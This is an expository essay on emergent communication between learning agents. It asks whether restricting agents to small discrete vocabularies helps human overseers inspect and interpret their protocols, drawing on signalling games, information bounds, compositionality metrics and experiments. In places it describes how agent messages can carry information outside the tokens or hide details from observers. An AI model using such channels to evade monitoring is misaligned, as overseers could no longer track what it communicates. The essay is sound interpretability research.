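# Do small discrete vocabularies make the protocols that AI agents invent easier for humans to read?

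## How agents come to invent messages, and what it means to read them

Emergent communication is the branch of machine learning that studies how artificial agents, usually neural networks, develop their own signals while learning a task together. The designer gives the agents a channel, a task in which one agent needs information that another holds, and a reward for success. The signals mean nothing at first. Over many rounds of training, the agents settle on an emergent protocol, a way of using the signals that develops because it earns reward. Such protocols often work well but are hard for people to follow. One proposal for keeping them readable to human overseers is to let the agents send only tokens from a small fixed vocabulary instead of unrestricted vectors of numbers. Judging this proposal requires knowing how protocols develop and what would count as reading one.

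### One game, step by step

The standard laboratory task is the referential game, in which a sender describes a target and a receiver must pick it out from distractors. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built a version that several later studies adopted. They took 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, and 100 photographs of each. In each round, two photographs are drawn at random, say of a dog and a car, and one is the target. The sender, a small neural network, receives both pictures, always with the target first. It computes a score for each token in its vocabulary (10 tokens in some runs, 100 in others), turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The receiver, a network that shares no weights with the sender, gets the token and the same two pictures in random order, then picks one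 of the pictures. If it picks the target, both agents get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

That reward is the only training signal. In an early round, the sender might by chance emit token 7 for the car and the receiver might by chance point at the car. Training then makes the sender slightly more likely to emit token 7 for similar pictures, and the receiver slightly more likely to point at such pictures when it receives token 7. Learning is hard at first because each habit is rewarded only if the other is in place. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) points out that a useful message brings the sender no reward unless the receiver already acts on it correctly, so early rewards are rare and a promising signal can die out.

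After 50,000 training games, the agents of Lazaridou and colleagues won 99 to 100% of their test games, using very different protocols. A sender whose architecture compared the two pictures feature by feature used up to 58 of its 100 tokens, while a sender with a more generic architecture used 2 and still won 99% of the time.

### From Lewis to deep networks

The philosopher David Lewis described the game in *Convention* (1969), long before networks played it. The book answers an objection to the common view that language rests on convention. The objection is that conventions are agreements, and people could not have made the first agreement without already having a language. Lewis starts with coordination problems, in which each person does best by fitting in with what the others do. When a telephone call drops, for instance, one person should call back while the other waits, and it hardly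 matters who does which. Such problems have several equally good solutions, and people can settle into one of them without ever agreeing to it. *Convention for One* (2026) still describes this account as arguably the received view in philosophy.

Lewis's signalling game applies the idea to meaning. The sender sees which of several states the world is in and emits a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players gain when the receiver chooses it. In what Lewis called a "signalling system", the sender has a different signal for each state and the receiver answers each signal with the right act. With $N$ states and $N$ signals there are $N!$ such systems, all equally rewarding, which makes 2 for two states and 3,628,800 for ten. An outsider can't tell from the signals alone which of these the players have reached. The game also has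 worse equilibria. In a pooling equilibrium the sender emits the same signal in every state, the receiver does whatever is best without information, and neither can gain by changing alone. With three or more states, some may share a signal while others have their own. Common interest therefore doesn't guarantee that players reach a signalling system, though people do well at the simple cases. *David Lewis in the lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) reports laboratory experiments in which small groups quickly developed signal meanings without explicit agreement.

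Computer simulations of the same process go back decades, mostly with simple agents and hand-coded inputs. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, date the move to deep reinforcement learning to 2016 and 2017. Deep networks let agents start from raw photographs and act over many time steps. Foerster and colleagues gave their agents a prison riddle, among other tasks. Each day a warden takes one randomly chosen prisoner to a room that contains only a light switch, which carries one bit and is the prisoners' only means of communication. The prisoners go free if one of them correctly announces that all of them have been in the room.

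### What can travel through the channel

A continuous channel carries vectors of real numbers, such as (0.31, −1.20, 0.07). Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) observe in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that such a vector is in effect another layer of activations, so two agents joined by it amount to a single large network. In their view, the discrete bottleneck makes the agents genuinely separate.

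Most discrete designs use one-hot tokens. In a vocabulary of five, the second token is the vector (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Any two different tokens are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the coding cannot show that two tokens are used in similar ways. Other designs send strings of bits. The two agents in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019) take turns sending binary vectors, a format chosen for efficiency because eight bits allow 256 messages.

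Prototype tokens are discrete in that the sender chooses one from a finite list, but each token has a learned position in a continuous space. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) multiply the one-hot choice by a learned matrix, so that the message is one row of the matrix. When their sender had to name one of nine landmarks, similar tokens came to stand for nearby places. They also found that one-hot tokens are the best choice on a noisy channel when all tokens are equally frequent, all confusions are equally harmful, and there are as many tokens as dimensions. Outside those conditions, learned positions can do better. *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* (2023) compares the three designs. Continuous vectors can carry the most information but lack properties that people can interpret, one-hot tokens give a finite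 vocabulary but don't represent similarity, and prototypes restore some of that similarity.

Agents can also combine any of these tokens into sequences. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), a message describing a car might read "22 2 0". The number of possible messages grows quickly with length, so even a small vocabulary can produce very many messages. *Emergent Quantized Communication* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2022) gives the capacity of its channel as the size of the alphabet raised to the power of the message length. Ten symbols allow 10,000 messages of length four, and two symbols allow 16,384 messages of length fourteen.

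### Why a discrete choice blocks the gradient

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to compute how a small change in each weight would change that error. When messages are continuous, this calculation runs from the receiver's error through the message and into the sender. Discrete messages prevent this. Suppose the sender emits token A when an internal score is above 0 and token B otherwise. Moving the score from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the message, so the receiver's error doesn't change either. Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2022) explain in *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the derivative of such a threshold is zero everywhere except at the threshold itself, where it is infinite. Because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives along the path from receiver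 to sender, a zero derivative at the message means the sender receives no correction.

The oldest remedy, a reinforcement-learning rule called REINFORCE, does without the path. The sender draws a token $m$ at random from its current probabilities, the round is played, and the rule shifts the sender's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(m),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a running average of past rewards. If the average is 0.5, a win makes the chosen token more likely in that situation and a loss makes it less likely. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the estimate is right on average but very noisy, and so slow to converge. Learning from reward alone can also stall altogether. Foerster and colleagues describe a case in which one agent sees a random bit and sends a one-bit message to a second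 agent, which sees a random bit of its own and takes one of two actions. The reward is +1 or −1 depending on both bits and the action. Until the second agent makes use of the message, every message earns +1 and −1 equally often, and the sender has nothing to go on.

Jang and colleagues' own remedy replaces the hard choice with a soft one during training. If the sender gives token $i$ probability $p_i$, the Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise $g_i$ and sends a blend of all tokens with weights

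$$y_i = \frac{\exp[(\log p_i + g_i)/\tau]}{\sum_j \exp[(\log p_j + g_j)/\tau]}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how soft the blend is. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and ignore the noise. At $\tau = 0.1$ the weights are about 0.999, 0.001 and 0, which is nearly a one-hot token. At $\tau = 10$ they are about 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, which is nearly equal. Low temperatures resemble the real channel but give noisy gradients, so Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it. During training the channel carries blends, so anyone watching a protocol form sees those instead of single tokens. After training, the system sends only the winning token. If the blends never become sharp, the receiver has learned to respond to messages quite unlike those it gets in use. A "straight-through" variant avoids this by sending the hard token forwards while using the soft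 formula for the gradient.

Vector quantization is a third method. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) developed it for compressing images, speech and video. The encoder (here, the sender) produces a continuous vector $z$, and the system replaces it with the nearest entry $e_k$ in a learned list called a codebook. Backpropagation skips this replacement and copies the gradient from $e_k$ straight to $z$. The training objective has two further terms, one that moves each entry towards the vectors it replaces and one that keeps those vectors close to the entry. The copied gradient is biased, as *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) acknowledges, but it works in practice. The quantized channel of Carmeli and colleagues is simpler because it only rounds each number in the message to one of a fixed set of levels.

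The three families remain in use, and *CtD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) lists them as the field's methods, but they perform differently. When Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, trained agents to communicate an eight-bit number, more than half of the runs with Gumbel-softmax succeeded, against about a fifth with REINFORCE. Vanneste and colleagues compared five ways of making messages discrete, all of which pass gradients between agents, and found that none was best in every environment. Some that did well in one environment failed completely in another. A difference between two channels may therefore come as much from the training method as from the vocabulary.

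### Inspecting and interpreting

Once agents have a protocol, an observer can inspect their messages or try to interpret them. Inspecting means recording, counting and comparing messages, which doesn't require knowing what they mean. For example, an observer can use a log to find that token 31 has become five times as frequent since last week. Interpreting means saying correctly what a message conveys about the world, or what the receiver will do on getting it. A finite vocabulary plainly helps with inspecting, and the case for discrete channels as an aid to oversight starts there. How much it helps with interpreting is an empirical question.

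Lazaridou and Baroni compare interpreting these protocols to linguistic fieldwork among aliens. The observer doesn't know where one "word" ends and the next begins, has only vague guesses about what the words refer to, and can't assume that the agents use a symbol the same way across contexts. Claims to have read a protocol therefore vary in strength, and it helps to ask which of four tests each one has passed.

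The most basic way to read a message is to name the state that prompted it. Foerster and colleagues did this for their prison riddle with three prisoners by sampling 1,000 episodes and drawing a decision tree of the agents' strategy. A prisoner who enters the room after the second day can tell from the switch whether one or two prisoners have been there before. Anyone who has the tree and knows the day can read the switch in the same way.

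An observer who can read a message may still be unable to predict the receiver's action, because the receiver may ignore the message. In one version of Kharitonov and colleagues' number game, the receiver could already see all eight bits of the number. The sender's messages still varied with the number, so an observer could have learned to read the number from them. But when the experimenters shuffled the messages among the rounds, the receiver's performance stayed the same. An accurate dictionary of the sender's messages would therefore not have helped an observer predict what the receiver would do.

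A reading should also hold in new situations, since several readings can fit the same records. For example, when the sender used only two tokens, Lazaridou and colleagues thought that they roughly separated living from non-living things. Lazaridou and Baroni later pointed out that a pair of agents could also win with two tokens by comparing the average brightness of patches in the two pictures. Both readings may fit most of the time on photographs like those used in training. An observer can find out which is right only by using pictures chosen so that the living thing and the brighter patch no longer go together.

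The most demanding test is noticing when a message means something unexpected. In a game that Bouchacourt and Baroni published in 2019, two agents had to choose the better of two tools for a given fruit, and either agent could be the one holding the fruit. The agents developed a different code for each role, so the same agent expressed the same meaning differently when its role changed. An observer who applied a dictionary compiled from one role to the other would find a meaning for every familiar token, but that meaning could be wrong. To pass the test, the observer must recognise from the messages and their circumstances that the dictionary no longer applies, before the receiver acts on them.

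## What a small vocabulary guarantees an observer, and what it leaves open

An observer can compile a dictionary of the agents' messages only if messages recur. On a continuous channel they almost never do. A log of a million vectors will usually hold a million different entries, so the observer must decide which ones count as the same message before counting them. A discrete channel doesn't require that decision. With a vocabulary of 16 tokens, an observer can list every possible one-token message before training starts, count how often each is used, and set an alert for any token the agents haven't used before.

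Advocates of discrete channels add that tokens resemble words. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that human language is universally discrete, so discrete symbols can help connect an emergent protocol to it. Boldt and Mortensen contrast such symbols with continuous vectors, which people can analyse only after transforming them mathematically. They recommend discrete symbols at "human-scales", meaning a modest vocabulary and short messages. They also suggest that emergent protocols could help explain decisions. If several agents each propose an answer to a question, try to persuade one another in an emergent protocol, and then agree on a joint answer, their messages help produce that answer. A faithful translation of the messages would therefore give reasons that contributed to it, whereas an explanation that a language model writes afterwards may not.

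This argument rests on plausibility. Boldt and Mortensen describe the idea that emergent protocols are more interpretable as an intuition that researchers still have to verify. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) repeats the hope that discrete languages will be easier to interpret, and adds that few researchers have studied in depth how to interpret agents' messages.

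### How much a message can carry

A finite vocabulary also caps what the agents can tell each other. Since $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ make $V^L$ possible messages, one message can carry at most

$$\log_2 V^L = L \log_2 V$$

bits. A single token from a vocabulary of 16 therefore carries at most 4 bits. A string of 32 binary digits carries up to 32 bits, which makes about 4.3 billion possible messages. Six tokens from a vocabulary of 64 carry up to 36 bits. That is $2^{36}$, or about 68.7 billion messages, even though a list of the 64 tokens would fit on one page.

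A message of $l$ binary digits can distinguish at most $2^l$ meanings, whatever the agents have learned. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019) chose binary strings for this reason in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, since a model's capacity is hard to establish when the space of continuous messages is infinitely large. Agents often convey less information than this limit allows, and experimenters estimate the actual amount as message entropy.

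An overseer who relies on the bound has to apply it to the whole exchange. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a cooperative hunting game that lasts up to 50 steps. An agent that sends one of 16 messages at every step can pass on up to 200 bits over the game. Information can also travel outside the tokens. Lazaridou and Baroni report that some agents learned to signal through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of what they said in those turns. One of the games was a negotiation limited to ten turns, where a free choice of when to stop could carry up to 3.3 bits, nearly as much as an extra token from a vocabulary of 16.

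### Discrete, small and grounded

A channel can be discrete without being small. Li and colleagues compared one-hot messages with bit strings. With 32 positions, there are only 32 possible one-hot messages but 4.3 billion possible bit strings, a number the researchers describe as beyond the human cognitive range. For comparison, they put the average vocabulary of a native English speaker at about 20,000 words and say that 6,000 to 7,000 are enough to understand most communication.

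A small vocabulary also leaves an observer to work out what each token means. English has far more words than most laboratory protocols have tokens, yet English speakers can read it because they already know what the words mean. They don't have that knowledge of an emergent protocol, even one with only two tokens. A token's grounding is its link to a thing, property or action, and agents create these links during training without telling anyone what they are. A designer who wants a discrete, small and grounded vocabulary therefore has to secure each property separately.

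Limited capacity doesn't require a discrete channel. If a sender transmits a number and the channel adds Gaussian noise, the number can carry at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + S/N)$ bits, where $S/N$ is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A ratio of 255 gives 4 bits, the same as a vocabulary of 16 tokens. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) builds on a training method that uses this similarity between discrete and noisy continuous channels. The sender adds a random offset to a number between 0 and 1, rounds the result to one of $|M|$ levels, and sends the level as a token. Together with a matching decoding step, this is equivalent to sending the original number over a continuous channel with noise, so gradients can pass through it. The channel is still discrete and can be very small. But because of the random offset, the same number doesn't always go out as the same token,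 which makes it harder to compile a dictionary of what the tokens mean.

A penalty on information, like noise, can limit how much a sender communicates. The method in *Learning what to say and how precisely* applies a penalty of $\log_2(|M|z + 1)$ to a signal $z$. With 16 levels, the penalty runs from 0 for $z = 0$ to about 4.1 bits for $z = 1$, so the sender has a reason to prefer signals with a low penalty even when the vocabulary allows others. Penalties also work for continuous messages. Resnick and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which penalize the sender for the distance between its distribution of messages for a given input and a fixed reference distribution. The average distance is an upper limit on the information that a message carries about the input, whether the messages are vectors or tokens. A designer who only wants to limit how much information the agents send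 can therefore use a continuous channel, but the observer still won't have a finite list of messages to tabulate.

### What reward leaves undetermined

Suppose that eight objects differ in colour (red or blue), shape (box or circle) and size (large or small), and that the sender describes them with three binary digits. A perfect code, which gives every object its own message, is one of Lewis's signalling systems. There are $8! = 40{,}320$ perfect codes, and all earn the same reward. Some of them give each attribute its own position in the message, so that, for instance, the first digit always shows the colour. There are $3! = 6$ ways to assign attributes to positions and two ways to choose which value of each attribute gets the 0, so $6 \times 2^3 = 48$ perfect codes, or one in 840, have this property. In most of the others, no single digit stands for an attribute. For example, a large red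 box might be 010 and a large blue box 101, so that changing only the colour changes all three digits.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, give general formulas for the number of compositional codes and the total number of perfect codes. They also note that performance in the game can't distinguish compositional codes from arbitrary ones. The gap between the two counts widens quickly as the codes get larger. With two attributes of two values each, 8 of the 24 perfect codes are compositional. With two attributes of eight values each, and messages of two tokens from a vocabulary of eight, about 3.3 billion of about $10^{89}$ perfect codes are compositional.

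Compositional codes become even rarer among perfect ones when there are more messages than objects. If the eight objects and three-token messages stay the same but the vocabulary grows from two tokens to four, the formulas of Ren and colleagues give 10,368 compositional codes out of about 178 trillion perfect ones, or one in 17 billion instead of one in 840. This is a theoretical reason to prefer a small vocabulary, and it fits what Carmeli and colleagues call a key assumption of the field, that a discrete channel with restricted capacity encourages compositional protocols. *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019) reports that its agents didn't develop the compositional protocol the experimenters were looking for, possibly because the available messages outnumbered the objects.

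The counts aren't probabilities, though, because training doesn't draw codes at random. Ren and colleagues argue that networks learn compositional codes faster. Suppose a training step makes the sender more likely to begin its message for a blue circle with the token *a*. Networks tend to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, so the same step also makes *a* more likely for a blue box. That helps if *a* in first position stands for blue, but it has to be unlearned if the code requires *b* for the blue box. Experiments are needed to measure how strong this tendency is in practice.

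A designer can also steer agents toward one of several equally rewarding codes. In the simulations of *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), a sender and receiver learn to communicate when many mappings from states to messages would support the same pattern of behaviour. The experimenters designated one mapping as natural, then either gave the sender a small penalty for departing from it or assumed that some receivers would take every message at face value. In both variants the agents settled on the natural mapping. A small penalty can be enough because the task reward doesn't favour any other code. But someone has to know which states to include and be able to write down the natural mapping in advance.

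### How long the dictionary gets

An observer doesn't need a compositional code to read a protocol. If eight objects have eight arbitrary messages, the observer can watch the game and note which message goes with which object. Seven rounds with different objects are enough, because the eighth pairing follows by elimination. If the code is compositional and the observer knows that each attribute has its own position in the message, the observer needs only three rounds: one for the large red box, and two for objects that each differ from it in one attribute. The difference is small here, but 20 two-valued attributes give 1,048,576 objects. The observer would then need 20 well-chosen rounds to work out a compositional code of the same kind and 1,048,575 to work out an arbitrary one.

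A code with a shorter dictionary can need a larger channel. Resnick and colleagues give the example of five shapes in five colours. An arbitrary code needs 25 dictionary entries, and 5 binary digits are enough to number them. A compositional code needs only 10 entries, five for shapes and five for colours, but each attribute takes 3 binary digits, so the message takes 6. A designer who limits the channel to 5 digits therefore rules out the compositional code. Two tokens from a vocabulary of five allow only 25 messages, compared with 32 for 5 binary digits, but the compositional code fits because each attribute gets its own token. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to readability unless the designer also considers how the channel divides them into tokens.

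The calculations so far assume that a token always means the same thing. In the prison riddle of Foerster and colleagues, what the light switch meant depended on the day, and each such dependence adds entries to the dictionary. If a token's meaning depends on the token before it, a vocabulary of 16 needs up to 256 entries. The maximum rises to 4,096 if the meaning depends on the previous two tokens, and to 65,536 if it depends on the previous three.

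An observer who looks at one round at a time can also miss meaning that depends on earlier rounds. Suppose that a lamp is on or off at random in each round, and that the sender emits A if the lamp is in the same state as in the previous round and B if it has changed. A receiver that remembers the previous state will read every message correctly. An observer who tabulates tokens against the lamp's present state will find that A and B each go with "on" half the time and "off" half the time, so the tokens will look like noise even though the vocabulary is as small as possible. The code becomes obvious once the observer adds the previous state to the table. Agents may find such a code harder to learn than a plain one, but it earns the same reward. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) concerns agents that learn to coordinate without being understood, so there may not even be one dictionary that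 works for both agents.

A vocabulary may be too small to give each state its own message. If there are 1,000 states and 16 messages, at least one message must cover 63 or more states. Resnick and colleagues work with a language of a million strings, and 20 binary digits are just enough to give each string its own message. With 19 digits, 475,712 strings would be left without one. *Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Language Emergence* (2020) uses the term "undercoverage" for a sender's failure to map each input to a distinct message.

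The reward largely determines which states share a message. Two states that call for the same action can share one without lowering the reward. For example, warehouse robots that warn each other about blocked aisles could use the same token for a fallen box and an injured worker if both call for a detour. An observer who translates that token as "aisle blocked" will predict every detour correctly but won't learn that somebody is hurt. Lazaridou and Baroni warn more generally that agents develop a code sufficient for the task, and that hoping for further desirable properties is wishful thinking. A larger vocabulary would make room for a separate token for injured workers, but the robots would have no incentive to use it. A smaller one would give the observer fewer tokens to learn, but each would cover more situations.

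### How far Quine's argument applies

Even a complete record of who said what and when may not settle what the words mean. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine argued in 1960 that this is true of all languages. He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. When a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". The linguist then points to other rabbits, asks "Gavagai?", and gets a yes each time. But those answers fit "undetached rabbit parts" and "brief stage in a rabbit's life" equally well, because both are present wherever there is a rabbit. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares this linguist's position with that of engineers trying to understand what a machine really designates.

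As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts in *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine argued that a linguist can't rule out "rabbit part" as a translation of "gavagai" by pointing to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. The linguist has already assumed a translation of "is the same as". If the native expression means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes is compatible with rabbit parts. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor have tried to strengthen the case against Quine, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard have argued that a sufficiently odd translation will always fit the evidence.

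Quine's second argument concerns whole theories. Different theories of the world can fit all the same observations, so two translators who agree on every sentence about visible events could still attribute different theories to the speaker. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines theories in every science, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that rival translations remain even after we have settled on a theory of nature, and with it all the physical facts, so there is no fact about which translation is correct. Robert Kirk responded that this reply works only if the argument about rabbits has already succeeded. Donald Davidson, Quine's student, accepted that rival interpretations exist but compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Quine never denied that people can translate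 in practice.

The observer of a referential game has advantages that Quine's linguist lacks. The designer chose the states and the possible actions, so both are listed. The observer can present the same state repeatedly, show the sender a rabbit's ear without the rabbit, or put a chosen message into the channel and see what the receiver does. Testing chosen messages is especially powerful when the vocabulary is small. If there are 16 messages and the receiver can be in 1,000 situations, 16,000 trials show how it responds to every combination, provided that it has no memory and always responds to the same input in the same way. If each message is instead six tokens from a vocabulary of 64, sending every message once at a rate of 1,000 a second would take more than two years.

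After a complete set of trials, "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" may still both fit. But readings that agree on all possible evidence also agree on what the sender will emit and what the receiver will do, so an overseer who wants to predict behaviour can use either. Readings that agree only on the evidence collected so far are more dangerous, like the two rival readings of the two-token picture game. This is the ordinary underdetermination Chomsky referred to. Interventions reduce it, and in a game with eight objects they can eliminate it. With photographs, a small vocabulary limits the number of messages to try but not the number of pictures. Nobody can list all the possible pictures, so the observer must guess which differences to test.

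People make such guesses well when they learn words from one another. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) shows that learners who rank candidate meanings by plausibility can learn words even if each use is compatible with infinitely many meanings. The linguist ranks "rabbit" above "rabbit stage" in this way, assuming that the speaker divides up the world much as the linguist does. An observer has less reason to assume this of a neural network, whose messages may more readily describe the average brightness of a picture than the animal in it.

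Reading all of an agent's weights and activations would seem to help an observer interpret its messages. The observer would be in a similar position to the interpreter David Lewis imagined in 1974, who knows every physical fact about a speaker called Karl. Lewis thought the right constraints on interpretation would rule out radical indeterminacy, though milder cases would remain, such as whether a word refers to rabbits or rabbit stages. His constraints included that Karl is rational and asserts only what he thinks is very probably true. In a cooperative game, the shared reward gives the observer some grounds for both assumptions. When interests diverge, as Lazaridou and Baroni note, a sender may convey only what serves its own reward, so the observer can no longer assume its messages are honest.

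A token may have no human equivalent. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) argues that translation can only pair utterances that have the same content, so it may yield nothing if the content of an AI system's messages has no counterpart in human thought. The paper also questions whether the usual methods could get started, since they look for beliefs and desires, rational action or knowledge, which the system may lack. It allows that something like translation may still be possible through the system's relations to the people who made it as a tool. Decoding methods that match messages by the beliefs they induce, instead of looking for an equivalent word, have a similar problem if no human message induces the same belief. But even if a token tracked some mixture of texture and brightness that no language has a word for, an observer with enough trials could still establish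 when the sender emits it and how the receiver responds, and could record the rule as a formula.

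## Experiments that vary the channel

Researchers can test whether a small vocabulary makes codes more readable by changing the vocabulary while keeping the task the same. They have run experiments of this kind since 2017, varying the number of tokens, how sharply agents choose between tokens during training, or the agents' memory. Most of these experiments use small networks in artificial games, and hardly any involve a person reading the messages. Instead, researchers measure properties that should make reading easier, such as whether a token keeps the same meaning from one round to the next.

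### Fewer tokens and less memory

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) studied when agents develop codes that people can interpret. Their game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. One agent, the answerer, sees an object. The other, the questioner, has a task that the answerer doesn't know, such as naming the object's colour and shape. The questioner sends a token and the answerer replies with one. They do this twice, and then the questioner names the two values. Both agents get +1 if both values are right and −10 otherwise. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. In all three settings they tried, the agents learned to answer perfectly for the training objects.

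With 64 tokens each, the agents developed an arbitrary codebook. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and identified the whole object with a pair of tokens. The questioner then picked out the values it needed. The pairs followed no evident pattern, and both (14, 31) and (40, 1) stood for a filled red triangle. Such a codebook has no entry for an object the agents have never seen. On unseen objects, they got both values right in 25.6% of tests, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

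The researchers then chose vocabularies that seem to fit the game exactly, with 3 tokens for the questioner (one per attribute) and 12 for the answerer (one per value). The questioner instead put its whole task into its first token, sending X for style and shape, Y for colour and shape, and Z for colour and style. The answerer then used the combination of its two replies to distinguish the 16 possible pairs of values. Neither reply had a meaning of its own, and the same token described different attributes in different tasks. The score on unseen objects rose to 38.5%, but Kottur and colleagues found the language "very difficult to interpret", even with only 15 tokens.

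Tokens took on consistent meanings only when the researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary to 4 and erased its memory between rounds. Without memory, the answerer can't tell the second round from the first, so it can't spread one meaning over two replies. The questioner sent X to ask for the colour, Y for the shape and Z for the style, and the answerer named the value. The score on unseen objects reached 74.4%. An observer still has to read each reply together with the question, since token 1 means "blue" after X and "triangle" after Y.

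| Questioner's tokens | Answerer's tokens | Answerer's memory | Possible dialogues | Unseen objects, both values right | Unseen objects, at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | kept | 16,777,216 | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | kept | 1,296 | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | erased | 144 | 74.4% | 94.9% |

Because the answerer lost eight tokens and its memory at the same time, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The smaller vocabulary alone would not have ruled out the earlier strategy, since two replies from a vocabulary of 4 still make 16 combinations, one for each of the 16 pairs of values. The test was also small, with about 13 objects (a fifth of 64) and six possible tasks for each, or 78 cases. The three scores match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78.

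### How much the agents convey

An observer has less to learn if the agents convey only what the task requires. Kharitonov and colleagues measured how close agents come to doing this in Guess Number, their game with eight-bit numbers. The sender sees the whole number, while the receiver sees its last $k$ bits and must output all eight. The sender's message is one token from a vocabulary of 1,024, so it can carry up to 10 bits.

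Let $i_s$ and $i_r$ be what the sender and receiver see, $m$ the message, $o$ the receiver's output and $l$ the correct answer. $H$ stands for entropy, and a vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". After training, the agents always respond to the same input in the same way, so

$$H(i_s) \ge H(m) \ge H(m \mid i_r) \ge H(o \mid i_r) \approx H(l \mid i_r).$$

The message can't have more entropy than the sender's input, because the sender computes it from that input. Knowing what the receiver sees can only reduce the uncertainty about the message. Once $i_r$ is fixed, the output depends only on the message, so it can't have more entropy than the message. The final step holds because successful agents almost always give the correct answer. In Guess Number, the left end of the chain is 8 bits and the right end is $8-k$, so if the receiver sees five bits of the number, a successful sender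 can convey between 3 and 8 bits.

The agents stayed close to the minimum with all three training methods tested. Entropy fell further when Gumbel-softmax training used lower temperatures, which make the channel more nearly discrete. Results were similar with vocabularies of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, all of which are large enough to give every number its own message. In a second game, in which the agents sorted pictures of two-digit numbers into between 2 and 100 classes, the messages again carried little information beyond the class.

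The exception was the version in which the receiver already saw all eight bits and ignored the messages. Training therefore did not simplify the messages, and their entropy stayed well above the minimum of zero.

Agents also found it harder to agree on arbitrary pairings when their messages were closer to discrete. Kharitonov and colleagues gave all the pictures random labels, so the agents could succeed in training only by memorizing which label went with which picture. At a temperature of 10, they got 80% of the labels right within 200 passes through the data, but at a temperature of 1, which makes messages more discrete, they stayed well below 20%.

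However, a message that carries little information isn't necessarily easy to read. The code that reports only whether a lamp has changed conveys one bit per message, but it looks like noise to an observer who ignores the lamp's previous state.

Low entropy may also make a protocol less like human language. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) describes an automated search for the settings that produce the most human-like emergent languages, measured by how well a model trained on them transfers to human languages. High entropy appeared to be necessary for good transfer, although the agents tended to use no more entropy than a given level of transfer required. Designers may therefore need different channels depending on whether they want a short dictionary or a human-like language.

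### Scoring structure

Message entropy depends only on how often each message occurs, so a compositional code and an arbitrary one can have the same entropy. Researchers usually score compositionality with topographic similarity, which measures whether similar objects get similar messages. For every pair of objects, they count the attributes that differ and the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one object's message into the other's. The score is the Spearman rank correlation between these two lists of distances, which is 1 if the pairs rank in the same order on both.

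Suppose four rooms each have a left door and a right door, and 01 describes a room with its left door shut and its right door open. A position-by-position code sends the description unchanged. A second code sends 00, 01, 10 and 11 as 00, 11, 10 and 01. Both codes give each room its own message, so agents using either one would win every game.

| Pair of rooms | Doors that differ | Distance in position-by-position code | Distance in second code |
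|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 and 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The position-by-position code reproduces the distances between the rooms exactly, so it scores 1. For the second code, the rank correlation equals the ordinary correlation, because each list contains only two different values. Both lists have a mean of 4/3. Multiplying the paired deviations from the mean and adding them up gives −2/3, and the squared deviations in each list add up to 4/3, so the score is

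$$\frac{-2/3}{\sqrt{4/3 \times 4/3}} = -0.5.$$

Of the 24 perfect codes for four such rooms, the 8 compositional ones score 1 and the other 16 all score −0.5.

People may be able to read a code even if it scores low. In the second code, the last digit shows whether the right door is open, and the first digit is 1 when exactly one door is open. Someone who knows this can read every message. If the researcher had described each room by whether its doors match and whether the right one is open, the two codes would have swapped scores. Topographic similarity therefore depends on which attributes the researcher chooses to compare.

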